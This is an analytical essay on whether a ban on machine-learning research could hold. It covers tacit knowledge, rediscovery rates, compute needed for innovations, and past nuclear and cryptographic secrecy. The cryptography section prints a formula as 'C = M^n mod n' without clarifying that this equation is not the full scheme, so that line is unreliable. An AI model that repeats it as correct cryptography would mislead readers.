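Collins's best-known case is the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. In the early 1970s he interviewed scientists at British and North American laboratories who were trying to copy it. The parts were easy to get and articles described the design, yet none of the laboratories he studied succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built a working laser. Advice from a go-between who knew the literature but hadn't built a working laser wasn't enough.

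One missing detail was that the lead between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short. The first builders of TEA lasers didn't mention this because they didn't know it mattered. Once somebody noticed, they could explain it in one sentence, and companies were soon selling finished lasers. Such gaps can last much longer. Collins later described how physicists in Moscow measured an unusually low loss of energy in vibrating sapphire. Western teams failed to match the result for about twenty years, until a group in Glasgow worked alongside Russian visitors in the late 1990s.

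### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied this idea to the atomic bomb. They argued that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned the skill, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented". A government that wanted them again would have the old documents but would have to repeat much of the original work. They suggested that uninvention might take a gap of about two generations.

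The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), gives the evidence in detail. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, provided for 18 scientists and 20 assistants because the physics seemed nearly complete. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical problems such as shaping explosives and refining metals.

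Countries that received the design also struggled. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain had an even better start because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. It still took five years. MacKenzie reports that the British could not stop their explosive castings from shrinking unevenly and had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape. Each of the British scientists had seen only part of the American project, so even as a group they lacked some of the skills.

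As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, these durations don't measure the effect of missing skill alone, because both countries also had to produce plutonium. Pakistan's programme is a closer comparison, if US officials are right that China gave it a design that had already worked in a test. Pakistan reportedly still needed several years to master the system of explosives that compresses the core.

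"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" argues that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on knowledge that isn't written down. Some evidence counts against this. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had, so written knowledge may go further once a team has basic experience. The paper also relies on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, who insisted that computer programs could not replace a designer's judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to say so, although the minority who favoured a ban also thought that judgement mattered.

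MacKenzie and Spinardi list three further limits to their argument. A later team would know that the bomb is possible, so it would not waste effort doubting it. It could recruit people with related skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives. It might also build a crude weapon that needed much less skill than those in existing arsenals.

Institutions can also act to preserve a skill they expect to lose. Gusterson (2005) describes how American weapons laboratories responded to the end of nuclear testing by training new scientists on simulations and old test data. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accordingly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions that support a weapons programme. The nuclear record makes it plausible that missing skill could delay someone with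 a leaked machine learning method by years, but it contains no example of a skill that disappeared for good.

### The skills of a large training run

In machine learning, unlike laser building, a computer carries out the procedure. An inventor's published code includes details like the short wire, whether or not she knows they matter, and anyone with similar hardware can repeat every step. This is one reason strangers could adopt RoPE and Muon so quickly. But code that works on a small model may lack something that a large one needs.

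Muon shows how such gaps appear and close. When Moonshot's engineers tried the optimizer on larger models, they found it also needed weight decay, which steadily shrinks the model's numbers, and an adjustment to how much it changes different layers. When they later trained Kimi K2, some attention scores grew out of control, so they added a step to limit them. A secret project with only Jordan's post would have had to find all three fixes itself. Moonshot published them within nine months of that post, and they are now as easy to copy as the optimizer.

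Keeping a run stable can also depend on judgement. In 2022 Google's researchers reported that the error of their largest PaLM model had jumped suddenly on about twenty occasions during training. Each time, they went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The same data caused no trouble at a different point in the run, so bad text alone could not explain the jumps. They had a remedy without a full explanation, which is typical of craft knowledge, but they could still describe the remedy in a paragraph.

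Running a large cluster also takes skill at finding faults across thousands of chips. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Some faulty chips produce wrong numbers without stopping, which makes them harder to find. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, someone with 16 H100s would have about one interruption every four months. Inexperience with failing hardware would therefore hinder a secret state project with a large cluster much more than an individual working under the treaty's 16-chip limit.

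Engineers also learn through many experiments which texts to remove, how much of each source to use and which promising ideas fail at scale. The failures rarely appear in papers. Most of this knowledge is what Collins calls relational, meaning that people could explain it but often don't. A former employee can state a data mixture as a list of percentages, or tell a new employer in one sentence that an approach didn't work. But the percentages may not suit a different collection of texts.

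### A 41-fold difference within companies

No study directly measures how much this experience is worth, but a recent comparison of models gives a rough upper limit. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning:

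```
ln(score/(1-score)) = constant + 0.79*log10(compute) + period + company + residual
```

The period term captures progress shared across the field, the company term captures a developer's average advantage, and the residual is what remains for each model. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent multiple of compute. For example, Microsoft's company effect of 1.41 means its models performed as though they had used about 60 times as much compute as those of small developers.

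Models from the ten main developers also varied widely in how efficiently they used compute, after the researchers had adjusted for company and period. A model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On the fitted curve, that is about the difference between scoring 30% and 60% with the same compute. If methods improve threefold a year, as the trend suggests, it equals almost three and a half years of progress.

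Know-how may explain part of the residual, since people in the same company can share documents and still get very different results, but the residual also includes every other cause that the equation omits. For example, companies build some models for programming or mathematics rather than for a high general score. When Mertens and colleagues used a mathematics test instead, the gap grew to 186-fold, and they suggest that some developers had deliberately aimed at mathematics. They did not measure run stability, judgement about data or skill at debugging.

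Their way of counting compute may also exaggerate some advantages. They multiply a model's parameters by its training tokens and by six, which leaves out the compute used to train any larger model it learned from. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, one of the most efficient models in the data, by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate it. Someone without a larger model to start from could not reach the same efficiency through skill alone.

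The researchers attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. A secret project without enough chips would therefore be unlikely to reach the frontier through know-how alone. Know-how could matter more for small, efficient models, which are also the hardest to control by limiting hardware.

### Tests of reproduction from a description

Researchers have tested more directly whether a description is enough, using AI agents, language models that can write and run programs over many steps. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the speed contest in which Jordan tested Muon. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard from 45 minutes to less than 3. In each of the 19 tasks, an agent receives the code for one record and tries to match the next.

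The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers. If humans cut the record from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cut it from 10 to 9, the agent would score 50%. The agents received either no hint or a hint in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a plain-language description, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these. The table gives average scores for two of the four models tested. Each range covers five ways of organising the agent's search for a solution.

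| Hint | o3-mini (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| Ordinary description | 16–26% | 6–10% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| Pseudocode and description | 27–38% | 20–28% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. OpenAI's model did much better with pseudocode than with a short paper, which suggests that the form of a leak matters as well as its subject. Errors also accumulated when an agent had to build each record on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

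These failures don't prove that the hints left out tacit knowledge. Many of the programs crashed, and a competent programmer might have succeeded with the same text, but Zhao and colleagues didn't give the task to people. The models may also have seen some of the records during training, which would make the scores too high.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests how well AI agents can reproduce 20 machine learning papers without the authors' code, and grades each attempt on a share of 8,316 smaller requirements. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning averaged 41% after 48 hours, against 27% for OpenAI's o1 model. Even trained people with a complete paper fell far short of a full reproduction in two days, though they might have finished with more time.

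Newer agents can do considerably more. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents improved the training code of a small language model without being told what to change. Each experiment was a five-minute run on one H100. A group of agents, divided into teams for architecture, optimizer and training schedule, reached a given accuracy in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one model outlines proposed changes for the speed contest and another writes the code. Writing code from an outline is close to the step where many of the 2025 agents failed.

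Agents can also gather some of the experience that a written method omits. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes agents that worked on a version of the speed contest for several days and tested new optimizers on artificial data before starting a full training run. None of these three experiments repeats the 2025 test with hints, so they don't provide an updated figure to compare with 46%. But they show that the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what an agent can do now.

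### How long the skill would last under a ban

Tacit knowledge helps a ban if skills fade once governments close the laboratories. A group working later from an old paper would have to relearn how to run a large cluster, and members of a dispersed team might each remember only part of the process. Iraq's nuclear programme bought advanced equipment and collected the published literature, but inspectors who examined it after 1991 found that a lack of skilled staff had held it back.

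Skilled people can fill the gaps in an incomplete description, so a ban is less effective while they are still available. A few lines may be all they need, and sometimes they need only to know that something works. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how the American bombs of 1945 led the Soviet Union to turn a modest research effort into an urgent national programme. The British test of 1952 likewise helped persuade France that it could build a bomb.

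Short leaks would therefore be most dangerous in the first years of a ban, when thousands of experienced engineers were still of working age. Hardware limits would also be strongest in those years and would weaken as methods improved. In the earlier example, the 16-chip limit stopped working after about 18 or 59 years, depending on how much progress slowed. The loss of practical skill over two generations would come in time to help only in the 59-year case.

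The skill might not lapse, because the MIRI treaty permits AI work on applications such as medicine and climate modelling. Engineers on those projects would still train neural networks and repair clusters, much as the nuclear power industry maintains skills that a weapons programme could use. Governments could ban that work too, but doing so would stop much of the research that the drafters want to encourage.

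### AI assistants as a substitute for experience

MacKenzie and Spinardi assume that skill disappears when the people who have it die or stop practising. A capable AI model weakens that assumption because it can store some of the skill in a file. Anyone who has saved the weights of an open model can keep asking it to explain a formula, write code for it and find errors, even if a ban has closed every laboratory. Companies could program their commercial assistants to refuse such requests, but they could not withdraw copies of open models that people already have.

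An assistant helps most when experiments are quick and need little compute, because trial and error can then replace experience. Someone with the 16 H100s that the MIRI treaty allows could run about 4,600 five-minute experiments a day. Each would use at most about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly a thirty-thousandth of the amount that requires approval. A person with a leaked description of a small improvement, such as a new optimizer, could probably get it working this way without the inventor's help.

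An AI assistant has far less opportunity to learn by trial and error in frontier training. A fault that appears only after weeks on 10,000 chips would not show up in a five-minute run, and each failed attempt could cost millions of dollars. Companies also keep most of their records of such runs private, so a model trained on public text has had fewer examples to learn from. A secret project would still want to hire people who had managed large runs, and an intelligence agency could watch those people more easily than it could a copied file.

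## Independent rediscovery

Even if a ban prevented all publication and leaks, someone who had never heard of a suppressed method could still discover it, because most of the knowledge needed is already public. Someone looking for a better optimizer, for example, would have the same textbooks, code libraries and old papers as the person who found one in secret, and the same reasons to want cheaper training. How soon someone rediscovers a method depends on how many people are still looking, what equipment they have, and how hard the method is to find.

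### How often two people find the same thing

The sociologist Robert Merton thought repeated discovery was normal in science. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used "multiples" to mean similar discoveries that scientists make independently, whether at the same moment or years apart. Two other sociologists had listed some 150 cases in 1922. Merton argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. In 1961 he had proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, gives his example of Henry Cavendish, who had made many discoveries that were still unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again.

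If Merton was right, secrecy leaves scientists with no reason to stop looking for a result that someone else has already found, because they normally stop when they read about it.

But Merton attached a condition that favours a ban. He pointed out that historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many searchers a discovery needs. If funders reduced the number of searchers far enough, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for some time. He was warning agencies against paying only one team to work on each problem, but a research ban would also reduce the number of searchers, and would do so deliberately.

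Critics object that lists of multiple discoveries count very different things as the same discovery. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, describes how two men in Pennsylvania made pictures like Wilhelm Röntgen's X-ray images six years before him and filed them away. William Crookes, who invented the tube used in such experiments, noticed that photographic plates fogged near it and blamed defective equipment. Whether all of them discovered X-rays depends on whether seeing something counts as discovering it. Some scholars apply a stricter test. According to *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944*, the economist Don Patinkin looked for a work's "central message", and on that basis rejected claims that several economists had anticipated Keynes.

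A regulator needs a different test for rediscovery from a historian's. A second method that cuts training costs as much as the first would defeat the ban even if its equations were entirely different. A researcher who sees an odd result and sets it aside does not undermine the ban.

Lists of famous cases also can't show how common rediscovery is, but Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that start from whole fields. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that another team reached the result first on about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database, more than one team independently solved the structures of 2.9% of the proteins. Formal disputes between US patent applicants suggest a rate of only about 0.02%.

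Clancy then asks what would happen if the first finder dropped the idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. For an important idea he tries 10% a year, and the chance that it remains unpublished falls to 12%. The 10% is only an illustration, but important problems attract more people. In one dataset, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.

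Periods of political separation also suggest that rediscovery is far from automatic. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides largely lost access to each other's journals, and the subjects of their papers grew less similar each year. In 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis described a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

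Clancy concludes that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Some of the most valuable machine learning methods may be like this, since small tests understate benefits that grow with scale. However, everyone in the field already recognises cheaper training as a goal.

### Public-key cryptography and backpropagation

The clearest case of a government keeping a method secret while outsiders found it comes from cryptography. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote an internal paper showing that they could in principle do without one. He had no practical way to do it, and for more than three years neither did his colleagues. In late 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician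 who had joined that autumn, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. Anyone can then turn a message M into a coded message C:

```
C = M^n mod n
```

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The recipient reads the message using p and q, which nobody knows how to recover quickly from a large n with an ordinary computer. A few weeks later another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ did not reveal any of this until December 1997.

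By then the secret had been worthless for two decades. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, together with a way of agreeing on keys that matched Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found this formula:

```
C = M^e mod n
```

In RSA, the recipient chooses the exponent e. Cocks's formula is the special case where e equals n, so it is hard to argue that the two were different discoveries.

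Secrecy kept GCHQ ahead of public researchers by almost seven years on Ellis's idea, under four on Cocks's formula and under three on Williamson's. These short leads are more worrying for supporters of a ban because very few academics worked on cryptography at the time. But those academics worked legally, held university posts, and could discuss their ideas and publish partial results.

Several researchers worked out versions of backpropagation between 1970 and 1986. It calculates how much each number in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust those numbers to reduce the error. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and takes about as much arithmetic as running the network a few times. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the general procedure in a master's thesis in Helsinki in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed a version in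 his 1974 thesis at Harvard and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described it in 1985, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it standard.

Whether these people made the same discovery is debatable, because a general procedure for calculating derivatives is not in itself a way to train a neural network. None of them kept their work secret, and the earlier accounts were available, but most people who could have used those accounts hadn't read them. The timing fits Merton's condition well. Few people worked on neural networks in the 1970s, and the method had little influence on the field for about twelve years after Werbos's thesis. When interest revived, three groups described it within about two years.

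### Knowing that a result is possible

People can learn that something works without learning how, which is a middle case between a full leak and rediscovery from nothing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and try harder.

One example is AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shape of a protein. DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 but at first described only the outline of the design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, without knowing the exact architecture or training techniques. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

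The academics trained their system for four weeks on 64 older Nvidia chips, which together are no faster than about eight H100s. Epoch AI estimates the run used 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half of what AlphaFold 2 needed. The MIRI treaty would not require approval for a run of that size. The team had DeepMind's outline, though, so the case shows how quickly people can work out the details of a method from an outline, which is easier than having the idea.

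Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024, but withheld the training method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek and Alibaba previewed their own in November, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. Epoch AI's author reports hearing by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach in about two weeks.

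But nobody knows how much of this speed came from seeing o1. DeepSeek had already published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method it used to improve mathematical reasoning, in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Employees who moved between companies may also have brought parts of the method with them. A publication ban would also remove many of these hints, because companies could not lawfully release a product that showed what a forbidden method could do, and a secret project would have good reason not to release one.

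Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a large shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even if a poorer company understood a rival's new method on the day it appeared, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so learning from others evidently doesn't replace their own experiments. Richer companies also copy from poorer ones. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10% increase in research by firms working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2–3%. It accepts that market value is not directly comparable with compute, but doubts that an effect of this size could make up for a tenfold difference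 in compute.

These doubts concern a race in which the leading companies keep advancing. If those companies had stopped, a secret project could spend years reaching a fixed level of capability, and a delay of three months would hardly matter. It would still need experiments and chips to run them on.

### How long a smaller field would take

A simple model shows how much a ban could gain by reducing the number of searchers. Suppose N people look for a method independently, and each finds it at a small yearly rate p. Together they find it at the rate Np, which gives:

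```
expected wait in years = 1/(N*p)
chance that someone finds it within t years = 1-exp(-N*p*t)
```

With 1,000 searchers and p = 0.001, the expected wait is one year. If effort fell to 1–10% of its earlier level, as Scher informally estimates it would, 10 to 100 searchers would remain and the expected wait would grow to 10 to 100 years.

| Searchers | Expected wait | Found within 1 year | Found within 5 years | Found within 20 years |
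|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 10 years | 10% | 39% | 86% |
| 10 | 100 years | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The delay from a ban depends on how long rediscovery would take without one. If the field would normally rediscover a method within three months, roughly the interval between o1 and its first imitators, cutting research effort to a tenth would extend this to only two and a half years. Cutting effort to a hundredth would extend it to 25 years.

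The table also covers only one method. If twenty equally difficult methods were undiscovered and the remaining 100 people searched for all of them at these rates, they would find about two in the first year. A ban meant to suppress all twenty would have failed by then, even though any particular method would probably still be unknown.

Searchers differ in ability, but the model treats them all as equally good. Merton thought that one scientific genius did the work of a considerable number of less talented scientists. If the tenth of researchers who ignored a ban had previously made half of the discoveries, the expected wait would only double.

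It also leaves out what researchers learn from each other, which matters most when a method depends on earlier ones. Suppose a method requires three discoveries in sequence, and the 100 remaining searchers together take an average of ten years to make each one. If they share each discovery, they take 30 years on average and have about a 1.4% chance of finishing within five years, compared with 39% for a method that needs only one discovery. If they work in ten isolated groups of ten, each group must make all three discoveries itself, and the first to finish takes about 97 years on average.

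A strong argument for combining a publication ban with a research ban is that it would make it harder for people who break the law to build on each other's results. But isolating them wouldn't delay a method that is only one step away from public knowledge, because ten separate groups would find it as quickly as one group of 100. Many of the first methods found under a ban might be this close, because everyone would start with the whole literature published before it.

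The last omission is compute. A searcher who can't run experiments has a much lower p than one with a large cluster, so limiting hardware could delay rediscovery even if nobody stopped searching.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Published papers give some evidence of how much compute a searcher needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where an innovation's original paper gave enough detail, Barnett added up the operations in all the reported experiments and calculated the speed of the hardware. The table shows six of the innovations, counting an H100 as 1,000 trillion operations per second.

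| Innovation | Year | FLOP in reported experiments | Hardware in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | Under 0.1 |
| RoPE | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1 |
| PTD-P, a way of dividing training among chips | 2021 | Negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla, on the ratio of text to model size | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | No figure |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | No figure |

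Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 methods with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The sixteen H100s that the MIRI treaty allows could repeat every experiment in the transformer paper in less than two hours at 40% of their maximum speed, but would need more than nine months for the experiments on multi-head latent attention.

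Developing nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Many of these produce mathematically identical results faster, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to check that it still worked. Some, such as PTD-P, needed hundreds of chips for a short time, so a limit on hardware would stop that kind of work more effectively than a limit on total operations.

Only 23 of the 36 innovations have a hardware figure, and 14 of those fit within eight H100s. Ten of the 13 without a figure took more than 10^22 FLOP, so their inventors probably had large clusters. The operation counts are more complete, and in 24 of the 36 cases, all the experiments together used less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the treaty would start to require approval for a single run.

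Newer innovations took much more compute. Seven of the eight that date from 2024 exceeded 10^22 FLOP, compared with five of the 28 earlier ones. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, Barnett estimates that the compute behind each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 3.4. If this continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, far more than the treaty would let anyone use unsupervised.

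That trend may reflect how much compute researchers had more than how much they needed. Companies with more chips run larger experiments, and Barnett notes that people working under a limit would be more economical. One entry in his list supports this. He traces the practice of raising RoPE's base to a September 2023 Meta paper with experiments that used about 10^22 FLOP, but bloc97 had proposed the same change in a Reddit post three months earlier. Meta trained further and tested the change much more thoroughly, but the basic idea had not required a company's resources.

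Other omissions make invention appear to take fewer resources than it does. Barnett counted the experiments that authors reported, which leaves out most of the failed ones. He also left out the earlier work behind each innovation and, in many cases, the later, larger tests that showed it was reliable. His sample comes from two families of open models, so it excludes any methods that closed companies have kept secret, and it doesn't cover methods for improving a model after its main training.

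The difficulty of testing methods at scale matters most for enforcement. Someone with sixteen H100s might find a dozen promising changes to the transformer without being able to tell which would help at the frontier. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable, but expects researchers who test ideas at scale to be easier to notice. So if governments monitored large clusters well, people could still rediscover methods in private, but would find it much harder to confirm the ones that depend on scale. Monitoring would be less effective against methods that show their full benefit in small models.

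### AI systems as searchers

So far N, the number of searchers, has counted only people, and a ban reduces it by frightening them, cutting their funding or giving them other work. AI systems that can do research would weaken this effect, because anyone who has such a system can run as many copies as their chips allow. If a ban cut the number of human searchers from 1,000 to 10, and each AI agent were a tenth as likely as a person to find a method, 9,900 agents would make up for the loss. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect.

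The *AutoScientists* and *Prime Agent* experiments of 2026 showed that agents can already do some of this work. The 34 runs in *AutoScientists* would have taken less than three hours on one H100. But both experiments used small models, and neither shows that agents can find or recognise a method whose value appears only in large models.

In April 2026 Epoch AI informally judged that AI systems were giving frontier companies' research a boost that was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years. The judgement may already be out of date.

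Chips could limit automated research even if the agents were excellent. Both the agents and the experiments they design need chips, so a group with sixteen H100s would have to divide them between the two. If experiments are the bottleneck, thousands of extra agents would mostly wait for chips. Scher notes that how much compute limits frontier research is not publicly established, and that studies of automated research disagree about it.

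Copies of one AI model are also not the independent searchers assumed in the waiting-time model. They learned from the same texts and probably tend to propose similar ideas, so 9,900 copies would make fewer discoveries than 9,900 equally able people. But this similarity could help secret projects that have no contact with each other. If two of them asked the same open model how to reduce training costs, they might well get the same suggestion, so keeping the projects apart would delay them less than if they relied on human researchers.

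Scher expects AI systems that do research to be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they run on consumer hardware. He adds that governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring these systems closely. Monitoring would help with models on commercial servers, where operators can record what the models do, but not with open models that people have already downloaded.

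## Earlier attempts to suppress technical knowledge and the law they left

Governments have tried to suppress knowledge about nuclear weapons, cryptography and a modified influenza virus, with widely differing results. These disputes produced much of the law that an American court would apply to a ban on publishing machine learning methods. No government has yet imposed such a ban, so nobody knows how researchers would respond.

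### Nuclear weapons

Physicists tried to censor themselves before any government asked them to. In early 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that the splitting might release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to keep their measurements private. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April it reported in *Nature* that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. The Americans then published too, so the Paris team's refusal ended the effort within three months.

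A second attempt, in 1940, worked better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on uranium. Authors kept their credit because the journals recorded when each paper arrived and could print it after the war. Louis Turner's paper on turning ordinary uranium into a new nuclear fuel, now called plutonium, was held from 1940 until 1946. A regulator of machine learning could record dates in the same way, which would weaken one motive for breaking a ban, the fear of losing credit.

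Szilard also persuaded his colleagues to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption, probably because his graphite was impure. The German project then relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because some German scientists suspected that impurities had affected Bothe's result, and purer graphite would have been expensive.

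Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, inferred from a lack of published papers that research on nuclear fission had become secret. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals for responses to his work and found almost nothing on fission, even from the physicists best known for studying it. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a bomb programme. Soviet spies had already sent reports from Britain, so his letter was only one cause of the programme that followed. A narrow ban on publishing machine learning methods would likewise show outsiders which subjects its drafters thought most promising. A ban on all new methods would give fewer clues, because papers would stop appearing on every subject at once.

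Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home from library books. Under this "born secret" doctrine, the information stays secret until officials release it, whereas other government information becomes secret only when officials classify it.

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how well this secrecy worked. It hired young physicists with new doctorates and no knowledge of weapons design, and asked them, working two at a time, to design a bomb from public sources. They chose the implosion design, which is harder than the alternative, and described the tests they would have run so that laboratory staff could tell them the likely results. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory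 judged credible. The physicists never built it, and a real programme would have had to run the tests itself. Even so, the experiment suggests that two decades of secrecy had not stopped outsiders from working out the basic design.

The best-known court test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified reading, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and planned to explain it in the magazine *The Progressive*. The government sued, and in March a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, forbade publication. During the case, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library that contained sensitive design information and that officials had declassified by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer,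 that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article that November. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

Nuclear secrecy failed to contain the bomb, which nine countries now have. It probably caused some delay, but nobody can separate its effect from that of scarce plutonium and uranium. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. The number stayed far lower, partly because of treaties, alliances and controls on materials. Secrecy also didn't slow research within the countries that had weapons, because their governments were paying thousands of people to do it. Those people had careers to protect and could lawfully discuss their work with colleagues, so they had less reason to leak than researchers whose whole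 field had become illegal.

### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on codes. When university researchers began publishing on the subject, the United States had no born-secret rule for it and relied mainly on export controls. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), warned a professional society of engineers in a letter that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might break those controls. He said he was writing as a private citizen. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped mailing its report on the RSA method for several months. At Stanford, Martin Hellman followed a lawyer's advice and presented two papers himself so that his students would not take the legal risk.

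The next year the government used patent law to place a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, had applied to patent. His university protested, and the government withdrew the order within two months. Another order, on a voice scrambler designed by a group in Seattle, lasted about half a year.

The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Many cooperated, and the agency objected to few papers. The arrangement did little to slow the field, and researchers founded their own cryptography conference and professional association at about the same time.

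In 1989, voluntary review failed to stop a paper that the NSA did object to. Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, had designed new ciphers at Xerox. The company submitted his paper for review, and the NSA asked it not to publish. Xerox agreed, but a copy had already gone to outside reviewers. One of them passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it to an internet discussion group in July. The government took no public action against him.

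In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. It soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before closing the case in January 1996 without charges. The rules restricted the export of encryption software but not of printed books, so in 1997 his supporters shipped the source code of a new version to Europe on more than 6,000 printed pages, and volunteers scanned it back into a computer.

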